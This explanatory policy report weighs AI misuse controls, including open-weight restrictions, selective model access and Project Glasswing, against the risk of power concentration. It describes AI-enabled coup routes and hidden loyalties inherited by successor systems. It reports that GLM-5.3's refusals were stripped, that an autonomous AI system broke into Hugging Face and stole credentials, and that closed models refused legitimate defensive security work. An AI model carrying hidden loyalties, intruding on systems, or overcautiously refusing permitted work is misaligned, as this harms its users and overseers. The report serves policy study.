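# AI policies that reduce misuse but concentrate power

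## What does it mean for a policy to reduce misuse but concentrate power?

Governments and AI companies have several ways to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from criminals and terrorists. A developer can keep a model's trained parameters private, so that outsiders can't download the model and remove its safeguards, or release its strongest models only to approved users. Governments can gather the chips and data centres that AI runs on, known as compute, into a few guarded places, or require sellers of computing power to verify their customers' identities. Both governments and developers can monitor what people do with AI. These measures all aim to reduce misuse, which here means people outside the developer using AI to cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack.

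These measures also give new control to whoever decides which people may use a powerful model. That party can usually use the model too, and can often monitor everyone else or cut them off. Power concentration is the danger that a government, company or small group uses AI to gain control that others can no longer check or reverse. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, separates "misuse for destruction" by individuals and small groups from "misuse for seizing power" by large, established actors. He considers the second probably the greater worry.

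Amodei counts power concentration as a form of misuse, while Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve that word for deliberate harm and classify power concentration as a systemic risk, which no single actor intends. Their classification fits a gradual shift of wealth and influence towards a few firms better than it fits a coup. The narrow sense of misuse is more useful for judging policies because it separates two threat models (accounts of who could cause harm, by what steps and with what means).

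### From intent to harm

Misuse requires someone with both the motive and the ability to do harm. Amodei argues that the two seldom go together, because somebody with the skill to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a career and a lot to lose. One exception was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, though contagious agents were beyond its ability. Amodei fears that a capable model would give an expert's ability to people who have only the motive. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that many violent people may lack the patience for a project that takes months, even with an AI to guide them. Amodei replies that the motive to carry one out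 "only has to materialize once".

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, divide the path to harm into stages that they call the misuse chain. An actor acquires the capabilities needed to cause harm, some of which have nothing to do with AI. The actor then uses them, and the harm reaches the victims. Afterwards, society responds by punishing the perpetrator or compensating the victims. A policy can intervene at any of these stages.

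*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* describes a case in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to find more than 40,000 potential toxins, including some with a predicted toxicity above that of the nerve agent VX. To harm anyone with one of them, an attacker would still have to buy the ingredients, synthesise the compound and spread it. A government could therefore restrict the model, or it could restrict the ingredients, as much of the export control connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention does. It could also equip hospitals to treat the injured and threaten poisoners with prison.

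At the capabilities stage, developers can limit what a model learns. OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2, which made the model itself worse at producing them. Developers can also block particular requests and outputs, or check customers against lists of known scammers and potential terrorists. These filters and checks generally require the developer to keep the model on its own servers. Anyone could download early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and disable the safety filter by removing a few lines of code. At an earlier point, governments and cloud providers can limit who gets compute.

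Measures tend to be blunter the earlier in the chain they apply. A language model that refuses to write anything about violence is useless to crime novelists as well as bomb-makers. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They prefer later interventions where those are enough, and think restrictions on capabilities are most justified when the harm is severe, other measures do little alone, or the restriction can be well targeted. Withholding model parameters, approving users one by one, rationing compute and checking customers are all early, blunt measures. But the tradeoff only weighs misuse against beneficial use, so the other threat model is needed to account for the power a restriction gives to whoever runs it.

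### Who could end up in control

Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. In *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. People can refuse to cooperate, which restrains the presidents and executives who depend on them. If AI systems did the work instead, much of that restraint would disappear.

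The controller under a policy is whoever gains the power to grant, refuse, watch or withdraw access. It may be the home government, an AI company or its leaders, or a foreign autocracy. A home government already commands police, courts and an army. Democracies have safeguards that stop their military and intelligence services from turning on the population, but Amodei points out that a government might get round these safeguards because AI tools need so few operators. An AI company has no army or legal authority, and much of what it would need to seize power would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. But it has the models, the expertise, large data centres and, in some cases, daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. A foreign autocracy could use AI to make its rule at home much harder to overthrow. It could also use AI to dominate other countries, which *It's 2030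 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) presents as a separate scenario from catastrophic misuse.

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest of these threats, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic states other than China that have large data centres, and finally AI companies. He runs an AI company himself, so he is not a neutral judge of where they rank, and he admits to some awkwardness about it.

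A policy that restricts one controller of AI can strengthen another. Amodei wants the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips and to equip themselves with powerful AI. That would reduce what a foreign autocracy could do and increase what their own governments could do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he also proposes letting the US government block the release of unsafe models, which would constrain developers but give the government more power over them. He would limit this power to four named risks and wants protection against political favouritism, because he doubts that either governments or companies can safely have full charge of AI.

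Hadshar describes a fictional scenario involving all three controllers. A company, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2035 its executives could seize control of the council, but they don't need to, because their systems already shape what the other members read and decide. The scenario is not evidence of how likely this outcome is, but it shows how a defence against a foreign autocracy might end up empowering a company at home, through a body that the government created for good reasons.

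### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which a small group could use AI to seize power.

One way AI could concentrate power is through an AI workforce loyal to a single person. A head of state might have military AI systems trained to obey them personally instead of the law. These systems would fire on a crowd if ordered to, which human soldiers sometimes refuse to do. This requires no deception, because the loyalty is written into the chain of command.

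Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against. An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to behave as intended while serving whoever tampered with it, much like a human spy. If such systems help build their successors, they may pass the loyalty on to later generations, including systems that a government buys for its armed forces without knowing about the loyalty.

The remaining route is exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, weapons design or strategy, which could let a group overwhelm opponents who have nothing comparable. For instance, a group with a large enough lead in hacking could disable another country's military AI systems or take control of them.

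None of this has happened, and Hadshar acknowledges how uncertain it is. Coups almost never occur in mature democracies, and a group that captured one government would still be far from controlling everything that matters. The experts Hadshar consulted also disagree about whether coups are the main danger. Some worry more about extreme wealth, and others about people losing the ability to understand what is going on. Still, coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when their leaders persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene.

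Policies against misuse affect the three routes unequally. Limiting a capability to a few approved parties directly creates exclusive access. It also makes hidden loyalties harder to find, because fewer outsiders have the model or equally sophisticated tools to test it with. It has much less effect on the third route, an army openly loyal to one leader, which depends on how the state trains and commands its own systems.

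### Why the same remedy does not work for both

Developers put a great deal of effort into training models to refuse dangerous requests, even when users try to trick them. This is a sensible defence against terrorists who use the model through ordinary accounts, but it does very little against the people who run the model, because they can order a version trained without the refusals. A government that took over the company could do the same. Better computer security helps prevent theft, but it does not solve this problem because the people in charge already have authority to use the model.

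Refusals may still help somewhat inside a company. If every version of the model in ordinary use refuses to assist with a takeover, and several people must approve any use of a version that would assist, a chief executive with bad intentions would have to get past colleagues or do without much of the AI's help. But much power concentration would consist of things that powerful people do anyway, such as monitoring dissidents more closely, and the model and the staff might see nothing to refuse. The remedies that do apply to the people who control an AI are mostly institutional: enough transparency that a small conspiracy cannot form unnoticed, internal controls that bind senior people too, and courts and legislatures with power over the organisation from outside.

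In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research he did at OpenAI, Richard Ngo says that people who fear small actors worry about AI being too widely spread, while people who fear large actors worry about it being too concentrated. He uses biological weapons as an example. If the feared attacker is a terrorist group, an openly downloadable model seems very useful to it. But states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and a state will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes a model. Open models might then be worth having for defence against a state.

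### The change of sign

Keeping a capability from some people requires someone to decide who those people are, and whoever decides is usually exempt. A company that withholds a model from the public still uses it internally, and an agency that licenses access to dangerous tools seldom needs a licence itself. A restriction that takes a capability away from most people therefore also widens the gap in power between them and whoever controls access, even if the controller is honest and only wanted to stop terrorists.

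Not every policy that reduces misuse concentrates power. If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data and keeps no other version of the model, nobody has the dangerous capability, including the developer. There is also a case for tolerating some concentration. If a technology favours attackers so strongly that defenders cannot keep up, somebody has to be strong enough to enforce limits on it, and a world without such a controller may not be safe.

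A policy changes sign when it lowers risk under one threat model and raises it under another. The table compares this with outcomes people often mistake for it.

| Outcome | Example | Misuse risk | Power-concentration risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of sign | A developer shares its strongest model only with partners it selects | Lower | Higher |
| Merely costly | A chatbot refuses all text about violence | Lower | About the same |
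| Ineffective | A downloadable model has a filter that users can delete | About the same | About the same |
| Bridging measure | A country learns to produce vaccines faster | Lower | About the same |

If a policy's only drawback is that it makes legitimate users worse off, more precise filters or exemptions can reduce the harm. Those fixes don't help when a policy lowers the risk of misuse but raises the risk of concentrated power. Even if a user approval system admitted every honest scientist and no terrorists, one party would still control who gets access.

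A separate complaint is that these policies are ineffective. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that efforts to keep a capability from spreading cannot last, because the cost of matching a given level of performance falls dramatically once a developer has reached it. If she is right, the protection against misuse wears off, and so does the exclusive advantage in that capability. But the registers, licensing offices and monitoring systems might well stay, and the policy would then still risk concentrating power after it had stopped reducing misuse.

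Health and environmental regulators met this kind of problem decades ago. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) call the danger a policy is meant to reduce the "target risk" and a danger the policy itself increases a "countervailing risk". Car airbags are one example. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener (1998) cites US government figures showing that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag that protected both groups would be what Wiener calls a "risk-superior" move. The bridging measure in the table is the equivalent for AI, since it lowers at least one of misuse and power concentration without raising the other.

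Wiener also cautions that some claims about countervailing risks are exaggerated, and that each needs its own evidence. This applies to power concentration too. The mechanism described above is a reason to look for it in a policy against misuse, but does not establish how much of it there will be or whether it outweighs the lives the policy might save.

Graham and Wiener found that regulators overlook countervailing risks mainly because these lie outside their mandate or fall on people with no voice in the decision. An agency responsible for preventing biological attacks could easily overlook power concentration for the same reason. But a safety regulator gains nothing when an airbag injures a child, whereas a controller may gain a great deal from control over AI, and so may have reason to ignore the risk even after noticing it. The usual remedy for a narrow mandate is a body with a wider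 one. Graham and Wiener refused to go as far as a single "physician king" who would settle all such tradeoffs. Esty, in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a 1996 review of their book, thought them too timid and favoured a small expert group with authority over the separate agencies. That was an argument about competent administration of risks such as pesticides and drinking water, but a central office with the final word on who may use which AI capabilities would itself be a controller.

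## Does restricting open-weight models reduce risk?

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and outsiders use it through a website, app or API. Restricting open weights might keep some dangerous capabilities from criminals, but it would also leave more people dependent on the few companies that run the best closed models. The size of each effect depends mostly on how capable open models are and who can afford to run them.

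### What the developer gives up and the user gains

The developer of a closed model can check each request before the model answers it. Anthropic screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down a user's account, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). A closed developer can also keep records of use, fix safeguards that people have bypassed, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls permanently, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anyone can then copy the model, share it, and run it on private machines that nobody monitors.

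Users also benefit from the developer's loss of control. Their data stays on their own machines, and the supplier can't change or discontinue a model they rely on. They can retrain it for their own purposes and pay only for the computing. Some safety research also requires the weights. But the same privacy prevents monitoring for misuse, because the developer can't see what anyone asks the model, whether they are a journalist or a hacker.

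### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI tested two open models that Chinese companies released in 2026, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, and looked for earlier closed models that performed about as well. It used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, and simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The open models trailed the closed ones by four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

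The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar estimates in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the result of CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.3, a stronger model that Z.ai announced in August.

| Open model | Evaluator | What the evaluator compared | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
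| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, as told by Vonk | Combined hacking measure | None named | About 4 months |

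A few months can make a large difference in ability. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

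Kimi K3 came closer in a simulated corporate network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and its builders had deliberately left a way through it.

GLM-5.3 was much stronger than GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and released only to selected defenders because it was so good at hacking. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks drawn from other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4%, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.2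 in none.

Anthropic's staff also tested GLM-5.3 on more realistic tasks. One researcher had it attack a copy of a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack for about $20 of computing.

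CAISI's results look less dramatic. In its ExploitBench evaluation, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best US model scored 100%. CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits, so CAISI's percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's. Both evaluations can still be right, because a model can be close to a closed model from April and well behind the newest ones. The security firm Irregular also placed GLM-5.3 behind the leaders. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests. No openly available model had done better in those tests.

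The lag between closed and open models is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before criminals can download a similar capability. It is also the lead that closed developers hold over everyone else, which matters for power concentration. Published comparisons may understate that lead because outsiders can't measure how far open models trail unreleased systems. For example, Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a "pre-release model" in use in July that was even more capable than its GPT-5.6 Sol.

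### Whether the safeguards hold

Z.ai waited two weeks to publish GLM-5.3's weights while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told the reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But only the training is built into the weights, so anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

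Fasano and colleagues tested how well GLM-5.3's refusal training held up against three simple techniques, ranging from misleading the model to altering it. The model went along with the simulated attack between 64% and 100% of the time. Vonk reports that removing the refusals altogether cost Anthropic a few thousand dollars of computing. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and was no worse at answering science questions. Other people had posted modified versions online within days of the model's release.

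None of the three techniques worked against Claude, but two of them require a degree of control that Anthropic never gives its customers. The comparison therefore mostly shows that keeping the weights private protects against misuse. It doesn't establish that Anthropic trained its model to refuse more reliably.

CAISI found gaps in GLM-5.2's safeguards without altering the model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks where CAISI asked it to develop exploits without saying why. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models did. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether the answers were correct, so the test shows that the safeguards are weak, but not that the model could help someone build a weapon.

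### How much danger an open model adds

The risk of releasing a model depends on the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, known as its marginal risk. A capable model without reliable safeguards doesn't necessarily add harm, because an attacker who couldn't get GLM-5.3 might use an older open model, bypass a closed model's safeguards, or rely on ordinary hacking skills.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, doubts that the added danger is large. On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, he observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is good evidence against an immediate wave of spectacular attacks, but weaker evidence against quieter ones, because attackers have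 no reason to name the model they used and victims often can't tell. A month is also a short time to plan an attack, carry it out and have someone trace it.

According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Lambert had also argued after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that critics of open models wrongly assume the weights are enough to reproduce what a model can do, when this also takes computing power and supporting software. Anthropic's $20 attack suggests that computing power is not a major obstacle to a single exploit. But Anthropic's own security researchers directed that session and knew what to ask for, so it doesn't show that a novice could have done the same, and the misuse argument is mainly about novices with bad intentions.

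Fasano and colleagues believe GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they acknowledge it can also help defenders. Any estimate of marginal risk therefore has to subtract the attacks that open models help defenders prevent or contain.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 showed how an open model can help a defender. Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share open-weight models, reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. The system used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

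Hugging Face's staff first tried using leading closed models to reconstruct an attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The records were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone conducting one. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. This also meant they did not have to send the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

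Hugging Face didn't know at first which model had attacked it. The intruder was a combination of OpenAI models, including the unreleased one, and *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* calls the attack accidental. Fortune reported that Anthropic's closed models Opus and Fable had refused much of the defensive work. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* also reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused another team's security requests.

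A ban on open models would have done nothing to stop the intruder in this case, and it would have taken away the tool that the defenders used. This is only one case, though, and the attacker was not a criminal. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. A closed provider could approve security teams in advance so that its filters let them work. The filters would then hinder defenders less, but the provider would still decide who qualifies as a defender, and a company attacked over a weekend would need to have been approved already.

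### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on Microsoft's website. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer can't control a model after release. But they oppose prohibition and want any protections to address demonstrated harms.

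The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that open release lets many more people look for flaws. They also think closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be hacked, they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure. On power, they say that open weights spread the gains from AI by making developers, cloud companies and chipmakers compete, and by letting customers avoid depending on one supplier.

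Dario Amodei responded in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July. He denies that the company wants to ban open models to protect its business, as some people had claimed, and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agrees with the signatories about competition and customer control. Both sides also want narrow legal remedies for improper distillation. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. Amodei says large-scale distillation has helped Chinese companies stay within a few months of American ones.

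The main disagreement is over whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders when both have it (the offence-defence balance). The signatories reason from cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and fix it before anyone exploits it. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Finding a flaw only helps defenders if someone fixes it and users install the fix in time, but both sides can at least work at similar speed.

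Amodei worries that biology, which the letter does not discuss, is different. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defending against it would take years even in the best case, pointing to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Giving everyone the same model wouldn't close that gap, because vaccine makers would still have to run trials, build factories and reach the population.

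Amodei presents his biological argument as a forecast. The evidence on open models is mostly about hacking, and AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking tests to other capabilities. Still, the asymmetry is plausible, and it affects how long a government should wait for proof. Waiting for demonstrated harm is tolerable if the harm is a breach that defenders can contain, but much less so if it is an epidemic and nobody can recall the model that helped cause it. Amodei would have developers test for dangerous capabilities before release. But a general-purpose model may help both defenders with software and attackers with biology. Unless the developer can leave out the dangerous biology, it has to release both capabilities or neither.

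Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run open models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power. Many other signatories build products on open models and would pay more without them. Google and OpenAI are harder to classify because they make their money mainly from closed models but have also published open ones. Anthropic doesn't release its weights, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk points out that Anthropic's concern can be both genuine and convenient. Amodei rejects a ban that would protect his company from competition, but he supports chip controls and action against distillation, which would also hold back its Chinese rivals.

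### Whose independence open weights protect

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America. In October 2026, closed models took the top eight places in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so anyone who wanted the best model had to use a closed provider. The ranking doesn't measure those providers' market share, and the signatories of the July letter, who warn of a few companies controlling AI, give no market shares either.

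Prices are better evidence that open models limit what closed providers can charge. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro was weaker than the others in these simulations. But on short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Customers with routine tasks can therefore switch to a cheaper open model.

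Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, is concerned with independence from governments. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident using AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses a closed model, the company can read what she asks, a government can demand the records, and a spy or disloyal employee can steal them. If she downloads an open model and runs it on her own machine, no company has those records. Closed models also generally require payment through a trustworthy bank, which excludes billions of people.

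Gladstein has helped train activists to use AI and says that the foundation has equipped dozens of prominent campaigners with AI assistants in the past year. They have built apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet goes down. These examples show demand, but they don't show how many people open models have protected or how much the same models have helped the governments that activists oppose. Authoritarian states can download open models too, and a state that filters the internet can block the websites that distribute them.

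Gladstein's accusation that the leading American AI companies oppose open weights is too sweeping, since OpenAI and Google signed the July letter and Amodei rejects a ban. But Gladstein's privacy argument doesn't depend on the companies' motives, because even an honest company with no wish to control anybody holds records that a government can demand.

### Who can afford to run the models

Many people who could download the strongest open models can't run them, so a dissident with a laptop usually has to choose between privacy and a model close to the best open one. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has roughly three times as many, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Vonk notes that GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware. Gladstein acknowledges that running AI on one's own device is still at an early stage, and that models small enough for a phone are too weak to power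 the assistants activists need.

She could rent a server, but the company that owned it could identify her from her payment, cut her off or answer a government's demand for information. She would still have more choice than with a closed model, because many companies can host the same open model and she could move to another if one refused her. Hugging Face could keep its data private while using a capable model because it had its own machines.

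The cost of computing limits misuse much less than it limits the spread of power. A criminal may need only one successful attack, and enough computing for that can be cheap to rent. Keeping a government or a giant company in check takes sustained, large-scale work. If a government can run a million copies of a model and a civil-society group can afford ten, publishing the weights gives both the same model, but the government still has 100,000 times as many AI workers.

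Open weights spread power, but only in a limited sense. They weaken exclusive access, one of the routes to an AI-enabled coup, because a capability that anyone can download is no longer a secret advantage. They also protect customers against a supplier that raises its prices or withdraws its service. They do little against a state or company whose advantage comes from owning more data centres, or against a developer using a model that nobody else has. Open models can also create dependence of their own. Gladstein reports that Nvidia, which sells the chips for running open models, has bought Hugging Face, a major site for downloading them.

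### Four policies that people confuse

At least four policies for restricting open models are under discussion, and they affect different people. In much of the public debate, people treat any restriction as a ban on open models.

| Policy | Whom it stops | Whom it doesn't stop | Whom it strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing open weights | Developers in the country that adopts it | Foreign developers and people who already have copies | Closed providers at home, open-model developers abroad |
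| Ban on domestic use of Chinese models | Law-abiding companies at home | Criminals and users abroad | Domestic AI providers |
| Capability threshold for release | Developers whose models exceed it | Developers in countries without the rule | Whoever sets the threshold and runs the tests |
| Export controls on chips | Foreign developers who need those chips | People using models that are already public | The exporting government and its AI companies |

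A ban on release would make most sense in a country that produced the most dangerous open models, which the United States currently doesn't. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in the world when it came out, according to CAISI, and two other Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, later surpassed it at hacking. An American ban would leave criminals with the same models as before, while American users who wanted an open model would depend more on Chinese suppliers. A ban that included China could delay misuse, but it would also give closed developers in both countries a longer period of exclusive access.

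When Amodei wrote his reply, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. He correctly objects that a ban would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the people planning them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would also stop companies from defending themselves as Hugging Face did. A separate argument for the ban is that relying on Chinese models could give Beijing leverage or introduce hidden security flaws. This concern about foreign control is a stronger reason to keep the models out of sensitive government systems than to ban them from every business.

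A capability threshold is more precise. Developers could publish models below it, including most models from startups and universities, and would have to hold back only those that testers found too dangerous. The precision depends on what the testers measure. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals intact, so its results on safeguards are a lower bound on what a determined user could get from the model. Whoever sets a threshold for open weights would have to assume that someone will remove the refusals.

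Testers would also have to allow for improvements made after a model passes its test. Interconnects explains that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 by extending the later stages of training. GLM-5.2 had no successes on Anthropic's harder exploit tasks, while GLM-5.3 had several. An outsider with enough skill and computing might improve an open model in a similar way. A threshold with a wide margin for such improvements will catch many harmless models, but one with no margin may miss dangerous ones. Whoever chooses the margin has considerable power over developers and could use it to favour some of them.

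Export controls act earlier, by limiting the chips foreign developers can train on. Amodei supports them mainly to keep authoritarian governments from overtaking the United States, and sees less misuse of open models as an indirect benefit. The controls can't affect GLM-5.3 or any other model that people have already downloaded, but they might lengthen the lag before the next dangerous capability becomes public. That would give defenders more time and the leading American companies a longer lead.

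## Who gains when the strongest models go only to selected users?

Under selective access, a developer releases a model only to approved users or keeps it inside the company. This can deny criminals a dangerous capability for a while and give defenders time to prepare. It also leaves the company, its partners and sometimes the government with a capability that everyone else lacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government tried several versions of this policy in 2026.

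### Who decides at each step

A company's own staff usually get access to a new model first. Government testers may get it next, then approved partners, and finally the public. Companies skip a step for some models and never release others outside the company.

The middle steps are based on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American codebreaking and electronic spying, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government such a model up to 30 days before other partners get it, and officials help the developer choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise a licensing requirement.

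In August, officials agreed on the details of the framework with a handful of leading companies and decided not to publish them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework seems to cover closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. According to a person familiar with the meeting, nobody has clearly defined either term. The list of trusted partners is also secret.

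| Step | Who decides | Published criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The company | At most, the company's own safety policy |
| Government preview | The company volunteers, and the NSA director classifies the model | None, because the test is classified and the framework unpublished |
| Approved partners | The company, often with the government | A general description from Anthropic, none from the government |
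| General release | Officially the company, but the government has intervened | Company safety policies, none from the government |

The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. Some people think this helps smaller companies catch up because they face fewer hurdles. Others told Nolan that customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved. Either way, smaller competitors have to guess at rules that the companies in the discussions already know.

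### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic started a programme for defenders rather than releasing the model generally, as described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

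The programme gives defenders the better tool first so that they can repair flaws before attackers have it too. Those repairs would remain in place afterwards, so a short period of exclusive access could bring a lasting benefit. The size of the benefit depends on how long the period lasts, how quickly people can make repairs, and whether the right defenders have access.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100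 million people, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

That is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours organisations that are already large and central. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. Several launch partners compete with companies that were left out, and Mythos Preview could have helped them do so because it was a general-purpose model that was very good at programming. The partners had agreed to use it for defensive work, which should have limited any commercial advantage, but outsiders had no way to check.

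### What the head start achieved

Partners that could fix their own code found many flaws in it. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

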